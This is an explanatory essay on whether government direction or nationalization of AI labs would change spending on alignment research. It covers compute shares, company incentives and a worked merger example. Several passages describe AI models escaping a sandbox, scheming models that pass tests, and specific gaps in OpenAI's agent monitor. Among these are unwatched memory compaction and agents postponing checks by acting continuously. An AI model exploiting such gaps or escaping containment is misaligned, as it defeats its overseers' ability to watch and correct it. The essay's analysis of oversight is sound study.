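# Government direction of AI development and spending on alignment during a security race

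## Kinds of state direction and what is being compared

State direction of AI development means that a government, and not only the companies that build AI systems, sets the goals, budget or staff of the work. It ranges from research grants to government ownership. Private companies lead the field now, but officials in Washington and Beijing increasingly treat AI as a matter of defense. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that some experts think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, could arrive this decade. If governments take a larger part in building AGI, they will influence how much research goes into keeping it under control. No government has yet directed a project at the AI frontier, so most of the evidence on what would happen comes from related cases, such as secret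 weapons programs and the way federal agencies buy AI today.

### Alignment research and automated research labor

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Checking is a large part of the work because a model can learn to give answers that its graders like without acquiring the disposition they hoped to instill, and outside observers can fail to see the difference for a long time. Many researchers worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

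Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Automated research labor is research that AI systems do instead of people, and its main limit is computing power, or compute. Some of it is already useful for alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to fix one known fault in a model, such as deception, flattery or a readiness to obey prompts that get around its restrictions. The agents' best methods could outperform ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. However, each person had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents could keep improving their scores against a benchmark. The experiment also covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure, which leaves out the harder part of alignment,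 where nobody has a reliable test yet.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a possible full program for automating alignment research. Many copies of the current model, Agent N, work with human researchers on techniques for aligning its successor, Agent N+1. The program ends with an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. People hand over more of the research with each generation. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming, and the hope is that each model will be only a little less capable than the one it helps to align.

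Timing matters a good deal here. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops that both depend on AI labor. In the capabilities loop, better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, developers use that labor to work on alignment, evaluate risks and develop ways to hold back when the risks are too high, which lets them use the next generation safely. Carlsmith thinks there may be a "sweet spot" between today's systems and catastrophically dangerous ones, when AI can radically improve safety but, given the precautions people have taken, still can't disempower humanity. He doubts that anyone can count on this period existing, let alone lasting. Staying in it is also risky, because the same systems could drive very fast progress in capabilities if their owners used them for that instead.

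In that period, somebody has to divide the labor. Moving a hundred human scientists from one field to another takes months of retraining or hiring, while moving automated labor mostly means changing what a set of chips is running. Whoever controls the chips can therefore raise or cut alignment work quickly and reverse the decision as fast, so it matters whether a company or a government controls them.

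### The share and the amount

The alignment share is the fraction of a developer's total research labor, human and automated, that goes to alignment research. The amount of alignment work is *s* × *L*, where *s* is the alignment share and *L* is the developer's total research labor.

A project with 10,000 units of labor that spends 5% on alignment does more alignment research than one with 1,000 units that spends 20% (500 units against 200). But the larger project also does 9,500 units of other research, against 800. If most of that goes into making models more capable, the larger project will probably reach dangerous systems sooner and have less time to use its 500 units.

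A government takeover could reduce alignment's share of labor without reducing the amount of alignment work. Suppose a company has 100 units of labor and spends 10% of it on alignment, and a state doubles the labor but halves the share. Alignment work stays at 10 units, while all other work grows from 90 units to 190.

Which measure matters more depends on what the alignment problem is like. If solving it takes a roughly fixed quantity of work, the important measure is the total amount of alignment research done before dangerous systems arrive. If every gain in capability brings new alignment problems, the ratio of alignment to capabilities research matters more. Carlsmith's picture of one loop having to outpace the other fits this second view better. Nobody knows which view is closer to the truth, so anyone who claims that state direction would be "good for alignment" should specify which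 measure they mean.

The share is harder to measure than to define. People and AI agents have no common unit of labor, so compute often serves as a stand-in. Anthropic is among the few AI companies to have given a figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how developers allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers one week at one company, and "safety" may include more than alignment.

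Other well-known figures use different denominators, so comparing them with the 6% or with each other reveals very little. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites two. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Because the pledge referred to a fixed stock of compute, its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which is a share of money rather than compute and covers much more than alignment.

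It is also hard to decide what counts as alignment spending. The same paper points out that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities too. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and publish how much compute goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, capabilities research normally takes 66% of a company's compute, and 20% under an agreed slowdown. They think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to detect a fall from 66% to 20%, but the error could be as large as the entire alignment share if that share is as small as Anthropic's figure suggests.

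### Alignment, security, misuse and reliability

Governments use "AI safety" and "AI security" for several kinds of work, only some of which is alignment research. Consider a model that helps a military headquarters plan operations. If a foreign intelligence service steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), information security has failed. If a terrorist gets the model to help design a pathogen, protection against misuse has failed. If it misreads satellite images on cloudy days, it is unreliable. If it reads the images correctly but misleads its operators because it has learned to pursue something they never intended, alignment has failed.

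The remedies also differ. Guarded buildings and background checks protect a model's weights from theft but don't stop the model from deceiving its owners. Defense agencies check a system's reliability before fielding it through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), but these checks can miss a model that behaves well because it recognizes the test. A state could therefore spend heavily on "AI security" while its alignment share fell.

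These concerns can overlap, however. The experiment with automated researchers counted obedience to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, as an alignment failure, but an official worried about cyberattacks would class the same defect as misuse. Some official work does separate the concerns. At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force, a US federal body formed in October 2026, commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Of these three areas, only model control is close to alignment.

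There is also confusion about whose intentions a model should follow. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute as a case of alignment becoming a question of sovereignty, because a company wants its model to keep to the developer's values and a military customer wants no supplier to be able to veto lawful uses. Research on making a model reliably follow its instructions counts toward the alignment share whether the developer or the military gives them. Whether the instructions are wise is an important but separate question.

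### Forms of state direction, from weak to strong

An AI project is state-directed if a government sets its goals, budget or staff, regardless of who formally owns it. Governments can direct projects in several ways, listed here in rough order of strength.

- Research grants pay for work that scientists or companies might not otherwise do. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which backs AI for scientific research, is a current example.
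- Purchasing gives a government the influence of a large customer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and The Cairo Review adds that company engineers work inside the agency.
- Release controls decide whether and when a developer may offer a model to others. In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and the same month Washington used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 for a time.
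- A government-organized consortium brings several developers or countries into one project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and companies that would concentrate the largest training runs at one computing cluster.
- Ownership can mean anything from a minority shareholding to a state agency. The US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. At the far end stands the "Manhattan Project-like" AGI program that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024.

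The order is rough, since a small shareholding may give officials less say over a laboratory's research than a power to block its releases. One form of direction can also lead to another. Intel was counting on federal grants that were not supposed to require it to give up any shares, and those grants gave the administration leverage to obtain a stake. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) cites Intel board papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warns the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation".

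Nationalization, in the sense that matters for research labor, means government ownership or direct command of AI development. A government can command development without owning it. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and direct scarce supplies. A president might in effect stop everyone else from training frontier models by reserving the necessary chips for a government project, although lawyers dispute whether the act allows this. Soft nationalization is government control through contracts, licenses, export rules or security requirements, without ownership. Some American critics also apply the term to equity stakes and profit-sharing.

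A government's motive for directing AI development is separate from how much control it takes. National-security framing treats AI mainly as a matter of defense and rivalry between states, and a government can adopt it while leaving every laboratory in private hands. A government can also own laboratories for reasons other than security. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) notes that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI labs, and calls for American ones that would serve the public like a utility. Such a lab and a secret weapons program would both count as nationalized, but there is little reason to expect them to devote the same share of spending to alignment.

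The framing matters most in a security race, where each state fears that the other's lead in AI would threaten its safety. This fear can lead each state to tighten control over its own AI companies, which gives the other a reason to do the same. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's safety commitments stand in the way of national security. American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized.

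### Where things stand in December 2026

In the United States, frontier developers (the organizations that train the most capable models of their time) are still private. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all belong to shareholders, and there is no nationalized AGI project. China's leading labs are also formally private or nearly so, but the state has many more ways to steer them.

Federal leverage still grew through 2026, mostly by improvisation. In June President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). On September 29 he signed another executive order, and technology executives signed a separate accord. The vice president presented the approach as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’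 executive order and industry accord*). The order also made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI, so the phrase in a federal document no longer implies a machine far beyond human ability (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The Super Intelligence Force followed within days, after Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Primack wrote that at the start of December people in Washington were discussing a federal stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use. That stake would make the state a part-owner of a supplier to the AI laboratories rather than of the laboratories themselves.

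The alternative to a state-directed project is now a private developer that already sells to intelligence agencies, expects officials to look at its models before release, and competes with other companies as well as with China. Such a developer no longer answers only to its investors and customers, and the share of its spending that goes to alignment changes over time. A fair comparison would therefore estimate how a given state arrangement would change the share that the developer would otherwise have chosen at the same stage of AI progress.

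Full nationalization has advocates and opponents. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for the government to seize AI companies without compensation, while Schneier and Sanders propose that it take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if the markets reject them. Adam Thierer opposes government ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

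## What pays for alignment work in a company and in a state project

A government that took over an AI company would share some of the company's reasons for paying for alignment work, but not all of them. To judge how the takeover would affect the alignment share, it helps to know what those reasons are and how much work companies now fund because of them.

### Why companies pay

Customers won't keep paying for a model that ignores instructions, lies about its work or deletes their files, so companies fund a good deal of alignment research, but mostly on faults that customers can notice. If a model would misbehave only once it had a real chance to seize control of something, its developer wouldn't lose any sales over the fault before then.

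Embarrassing incidents can lead a company to do more alignment work. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, these two events led OpenAI to put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, on its newest models for two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down, but by late September both companies had reported slowing this kind of training to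 improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

Regulation adds a little. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't set how much they must spend. Liability could do more, since it makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. If an accident with probability *p* would do damage *D*, society's expected loss is *p* × *D*, while the company's is at most *p* × *W*, where *W* is what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a $10 trillion disaster. Research that cuts the probability by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to society and no more than $10 billion to the company, so a profit-minded board would reject it if it cost $50 billion.

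If anyone at a company covers that gap, it will be founders and staff who think the danger is real. Anthropic has written some of that concern into its legal structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its public share sale, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and says that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. In practice, the company's alignment budget therefore depends heavily on the founders' beliefs.

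*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the critic Nathan Calvin. Amodei lists costly choices the company has made, including strict filters against biological weapons, a delay in releasing the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and the clash with the Pentagon. Calvin's criticisms include Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were acceptable, which Amodei defends as necessary flexibility. Amodei's examples are decent evidence that the founders will forgo revenue, but most of them concern misuse, politics or the choice of customers, so they are weaker evidence of what the founders would give up for alignment research.

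OpenAI's leaders express similar worries. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. But OpenAI's history shows that such convictions can do little to secure chips for alignment work when researchers have to compete for them.

### How much companies spend

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to a new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team when it requested chips, and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI had published no schedule for handing over the compute, so outsiders could not detect the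 shortfall as it happened.

The best private baseline is still Anthropic's 6% for safety work in July 2026. EconoTimes reports that in the same week, about 12% of the company's research compute went to work that AI systems drove themselves. The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research. The 6% is a share of compute and excludes salaries. Alignment researchers probably use less compute per person than colleagues who train large models, so alignment's share of human labor is probably higher than its share of compute.

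OpenAI's most recent figure is for its new monitoring system, which Constantin reports adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this. If the system covered half of OpenAI's computing, it would use about 9% of the new total (0.1 ÷ 1.1). Most of that would be the running cost of supervising models, which would count as research only where it taught people something about how models misbehave.

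### What the money has achieved

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published two assessments in October 2026 that give some idea of what private safety work had accomplished by the summer.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known faults would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe arising from known faults, or from hidden ones that appear only in certain situations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report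 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. If the reviewers are right, much of the present safety will disappear as the models improve, unless alignment work catches up.

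The other assessment tested how well OpenAI watches its own AI agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks that one METR employee and one employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent looking for ways an agent could escape or disable the monitor. They had access to the company's code and interviewed about a dozen engineers and researchers. Some of what they found appears in Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026):

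- Between 75% and 94% of the agent activity of OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and 99.2% for its internal coding agents. The monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the test began.
- The monitor skipped the moments when an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work. That left about 10% of the coding agents' eligible activity unwatched from May to July.
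- The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could have postponed the check indefinitely by continuing to act.
- Another flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the testers have not checked. Its staff had spotted the memory problem before the testers arrived, and the exercise did not cover improvements then in progress. Even so, OpenAI is one of the richest private developers, and two people were able to find gaps in its supervision within three weeks.

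METR had much deeper access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The redactions show that competition between companies limits what outsiders can learn about safety even where nothing is classified.

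All this inspection happens with the companies' permission. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has social ties to the people it evaluates, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The blunt October review counts against the suspicion that friendship keeps METR quiet, but it doesn't change METR's lack of authority. In November OpenAI began its own program with evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

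### What would pay for it in a state project

Armed forces use the term "mission assurance" for the work of making sure that whatever a mission depends on will function when needed. A model that deceives its operators during a campaign would be a clear failure of mission assurance, so a defense ministry has its own reason to fund alignment. Commanders also depend on obedience, and an officer who would never tolerate a subordinate with a private agenda has no reason to tolerate a model with one. But this motive has much the same limitation as a customer's, because commanders will pay to fix what goes wrong in exercises, and a scheming model would behave well in those.

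A legislature can set aside a sum for alignment research by law, so that managers can't quietly spend it on something else. OpenAI's Superalignment team badly needed that protection. But a fixed dollar amount doesn't protect alignment's share of the budget. If lawmakers set aside $1 billion of a $10 billion project and other spending then raises the total to $30 billion, alignment's share falls from 10% to 3.3% while the project still complies with the law. To hold the share steady, lawmakers would have to fix a percentage, preferably of compute.

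Finally, a government is responsible for its whole population. If AI systems escape human control, the harm falls on voters whether or not they bought the product. Advocates of public ownership rely heavily on this point as one of three premises in their argument that a state would spend more on alignment.

### The case that a state would spend more

A national project has no commercial rival at home. When a private developer uses chips for alignment work, those chips aren't helping it stay ahead. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to build better AI, and that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement. Anthropic says it would expect its published measurements, including the allocation of compute, to change if developers coordinated on the pace of progress. It doesn't say in which direction,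 but less pressure to race would plausibly free some compute for safety.

A state project in a security race still has a rival abroad, however. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a general could say the same about China. Merging the domestic companies helps only if it gives the project more time to spare, which depends on its lead. The merger also removes the customers who could have switched to a better-behaved competitor.

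The premise that a government takes wider responsibility than a company follows from the limit on a company's liability. A government that weighed the entire $10 trillion loss would pay for research that a $1 trillion company would refuse. But the officials who make the decision don't personally bear the loss any more than executives do, and many will have left office before the consequences arrive. US law also bars most lawsuits over harm from officials' policy judgments, so a state project could face less legal pressure than a company. Defeat by a foreign power would also hurt the whole population, so a government that takes its wider responsibility seriously might decide to hurry if its officials fear China more than losing control of AI.

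The remaining premise is that alignment's budget is small and therefore easy to enlarge. A project that started from Anthropic's 6% could double its alignment compute by cutting everything else by about 6%, or increase it fivefold, to 30%, by cutting everything else by about a quarter. Capabilities spending is much harder to multiply. Anthropic alone has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and few governments could add that much. So an extra $10 billion of public money would expand alignment work by a far larger proportion than capabilities work.

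The arithmetic is sound, but it also applies to companies, and they still spend only a small share on alignment, so cost can't be the main obstacle. How much a sudden, large increase in funding would help is also unclear. Loss-of-control risk has no settled measure, as Cotra points out, so managers with a large budget and a deadline would be tempted to spend the money on raising scores on whatever benchmarks exist. Still, this argument about cost is the most convincing reason to expect a state to spend more, since it requires only that somebody in authority decide to do it.

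### The case that a state would spend less

Skeptics argue first that few officials can tell promising alignment research from work that merely sounds relevant, and that people rarely fight for a budget they don't understand. The R Street Institute's Adam Thierer, whose concern is innovation, warns that public ownership would leave officials to decide which technical solutions get developed. Alignment would suffer as much as any other field, and perhaps more, because researchers still disagree about which approaches can work.

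A state that took over a laboratory would get its researchers, at least at first, and could also hire outside evaluators. In the OpenAI exercise, two capable outsiders found a lot, but they needed a dozen insiders to explain the system to them. The government's expertise would therefore last only as long as such insiders stayed.

The mission is a bigger worry. If a government founds a project to beat another country to AGI, politicians will judge it by what its models can do, and its directors will treat alignment as overhead. Companies face some of this pressure too, since Anthropic's business plan also depends on AI that improves AI. The difference may depend on what the founding documents require. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and a legislature could write a similar goal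 into a state project's charter. But Anthropic already has such a goal and used 6% of its research compute for safety, so a charter that doesn't specify a share probably wouldn't raise it by much.

A state project could also lose safety-minded staff. Ackerman mentions Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Researchers who find a private company too reckless may well refuse to work for a military project, and secrecy rules could exclude others who would have stayed. But companies lose such people too, as OpenAI did in 2024, and some who distrust the profit motive might prefer a public employer.

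The bargaining power of researchers who stay matters most here. A researcher at a private laboratory can threaten to join a competitor, and managers who need scarce talent have to listen. If the state merges the laboratories into one project, researchers who quit would have to leave the field or the country. The merger therefore removes some of the pressure to fund alignment work, along with the commercial pressure to neglect it.

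### If most of the researchers are AI systems

These arguments all assume that a project needs its scientists. In June 2026 the AI commentator Andrew Curran argued that once AI systems do the research, a state could run the laboratories without their staff. The machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch replied that this would remove the people who object to reckless policy.

Nobody can run a frontier laboratory that way yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, and hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic's AI model led about 26% of the company's development tasks. A government that seized either company today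 and lost its staff would have plenty of compute but few people who knew how to use it.

If that changes, Curran's scenario weakens the objection about expertise, because a state could run as many copies of a capable AI researcher as its chips allowed. OpenAI makes the related point that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Somebody would still have to decide whether the results were trustworthy, which is hardest for the kinds of misalignment that nobody can measure.

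Alignment work has much more room to grow when the researchers are AIs. A director with 100,000 AI researchers could move 24,000 of them to alignment in an afternoon, raising its share from 6% to 30% without hiring anyone. The director could also cut the share to 1% just as quickly. The project's mission and its officials' beliefs therefore matter far more than they would in a laboratory staffed by people.

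It also makes Kirsch's reply hard to rebut. Human staff can slow a bad decision by refusing an assignment, resigning or warning the public. A government might train AI models that do research to raise objections too, but the commanders who want obedient systems would have a reason to train them not to. Perfect alignment to the project's leadership would make the problem worse, because the models would carry out a reckless research plan exactly as ordered.

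Staff also find faults in the supervision of AI systems. OpenAI's employees found the gap in the memory checks before the outside testers did, and a laboratory without employees would have to rely on AI systems to find such faults. A government could keep a small group of human inspectors with access to the computing logs and the power to stop a training run. That would cost very little compared with the chips, but the inspectors would need legal protection from the officials whose decisions they were checking, because a walkout could no longer stop those officials.

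## How merging labs would change the time available for alignment

Merging a country's leading AI labs into one national project might give alignment researchers more time to work before dangerous systems arrive. The project would have only foreign competitors, and if it were far enough ahead of them, it could pause capabilities research and put most of its labor into alignment. The possible gain is much larger than that from adding a few percentage points to the usual alignment budget, but it depends on several conditions being met.

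### How a merger could create time

The argument has four steps:

1. The government puts the labs under one management, so none of them has to hurry to keep up with the others.
2. The project pools the labs' chips, which lets it train larger models and run more AI researchers than any single lab could.
3. The extra speed increases the project's lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of its nearest foreign rival.
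4. When its systems become dangerous, the project spends part of the lead. It moves labor from capabilities to alignment and lets the rival catch up partway.

So the project would go faster at first in order to go slower later. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, accepts that the bigger the American lead over China, the less reason the United States has to race. Davidson and Hadshar think a pause would be most valuable between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens humanity's survival. This period is close to Carlsmith's "sweet spot", when AI systems can do much of the alignment work themselves.

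Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call a national AI project too dangerous to pursue, but they agree that centralizing development could extend the project's lead and give it more "breathing room".

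### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Three labs have 100 units of research labor each and spend 5% of it on alignment. Over a year, they have 300 × 12 = 3,600 unit-months of labor and spend 180 of them on alignment.

Now suppose the labs merge. The project keeps the 5% share for nine months, then spends part of its lead by raising the share to 80% for three months:

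300 × 9 × 0.05 + 300 × 3 × 0.80 = 135 + 720 = 855 unit-months

Alignment gets almost five times as much labor as before, and its share for the year is about 24%. Suppose instead that the merger provokes the foreign rival into speeding up, and the project's leaders decide they can't spare any of their lead and cut the routine share to 3%. Alignment then gets 300 × 12 × 0.03 = 108 unit-months, 40% less than the separate labs gave it.

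| Case | Alignment work (unit-months) | Alignment share | Other research (unit-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate labs | 180 | 5% | 3,420 |
| Merged, no lead spent, share unchanged | 180 | 5% | 3,420 |
| Merged, three months at 80% | 855 | 24% | 2,745 |
| Merged, rival provoked, share cut | 108 | 3% | 3,492 |

The merger by itself adds nothing in this example. Nearly all the gain comes from the three months when the project spends its lead. Doubling the routine share to 10% for the whole year would yield only 360 unit-months. Even a project that had cut its routine share to 3% could make up the loss with about ten days at 80%.

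Because of those three months, the project does 675 fewer unit-months of other research, which is about 2.4 months of progress at its normal rate. It therefore needs a lead of more than 2.4 months to stay in front, and its leaders have to be confident that they have one.

If the only possible outcomes were the 855 and the 108, a merger would increase the expected amount of alignment work as long as the chance of using the lead for alignment was above about 10%. That threshold is low, but the average is a bit misleading, because whenever the lead wasn't used this way, alignment would get less labor than before while two states raced harder.

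The example also treats every unit of labor as equally useful. Going from 5% to 80% would multiply alignment labor by sixteen overnight. Most of the new labor would have to come from AI systems, and some of it would be wasted. Even if the work in those three months were only a quarter as productive as usual, the year's total would be worth 315 unit-months, still well above 180.

### How much of a lead pooling could add

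Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the effect on computing power for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They assumed that the US government would consolidate private AI chips and spend as large a share of the economy as the Apollo program did at its peak. That is about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year, for three years. They also assumed that:

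- 80% of the money would go on hardware.
- The computing power that a dollar buys would grow by 30% a year.
- The chips would run for 100 days at 40% of their capacity, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles their speed.

On these assumptions, the project could train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training). A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power. Berg and Ho thought this feasible because power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

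About half of the two-year gain depends on new spending. Consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so that is worth about one year of growth. The one-year figure is more relevant for judging a merger.

Berg and Ho list several reasons for doubt. They assumed funding and political support, and they left out the price rises that such large orders would cause. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Very large training runs also need preparatory experiments, which take time regardless of funding. No national project had begun by December 2026, so the 2027 date now looks out of reach, although a project that started later might still get a year or two ahead of the trend.

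A government could also requisition chips from owners other than the frontier labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. A government might therefore gain more compute by requisitioning these chips than by only merging the labs. The amount available outside the labs could shrink within a few years if the top labs take a much larger share of the world's chips.

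More recent evidence suggests that chips may matter less to a lead than these estimates imply. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. These included models that set new performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The training run that Berg and Ho imagined would be at least 2,000 times larger than any run under 10²⁶ FLOP, though a few of that year's Claude models may have used more.

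If better methods drive progress more than bigger training runs do, pooling chips would add less than a year to the lead. A merger would also pool the labs' secret methods, but nobody outside the labs knows how much that would help. Methods are also easier to steal than data centers, and a rival that had them would need fewer chips to catch up. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) worries that computing clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Someone replied that this makes covert projects easier, so a pause couldn't last as long. But labs also use chips to run experiments and AIs that do research, so a project with many more chips would probably find better methods sooner. A year is probably an optimistic guess for how much a merger alone would add to the lead.

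If merging labs lets the project reach dangerous systems 12 months ahead of the trend, and the project then pauses for three months, alignment researchers have nine months less calendar time than they would have had without the merger. They might still get more done, because during the pause they would have better AI systems to study and far more automated labor. If the project never pauses, they lose the full 12 months.

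### What could keep the lead from growing

Putting labs under one management might not end the rivalry between them, because, as Forethought points out, teams could still race each other inside a single project. If three former labs all wanted the next big training run, managers would be tempted to give the chips to whichever had the most impressive results, and alignment work would again slow a team down.

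Forethought also expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and thinks having fewer projects could reduce innovation. Either effect could cancel the speed gained from pooling. Barnett and Scher say that bureaucracy, civilian advisers and cautious leaders might make a national project race less. That is possible, but bureaucratic delay gives alignment researchers no extra chips, and the foreign rival keeps developing AI in the meantime.

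China's reaction is harder to predict. Forethought thinks merging American labs would probably prompt China to speed up and perhaps merge its own. The US lead might then stay the same, or shrink if China proved better at centralizing. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

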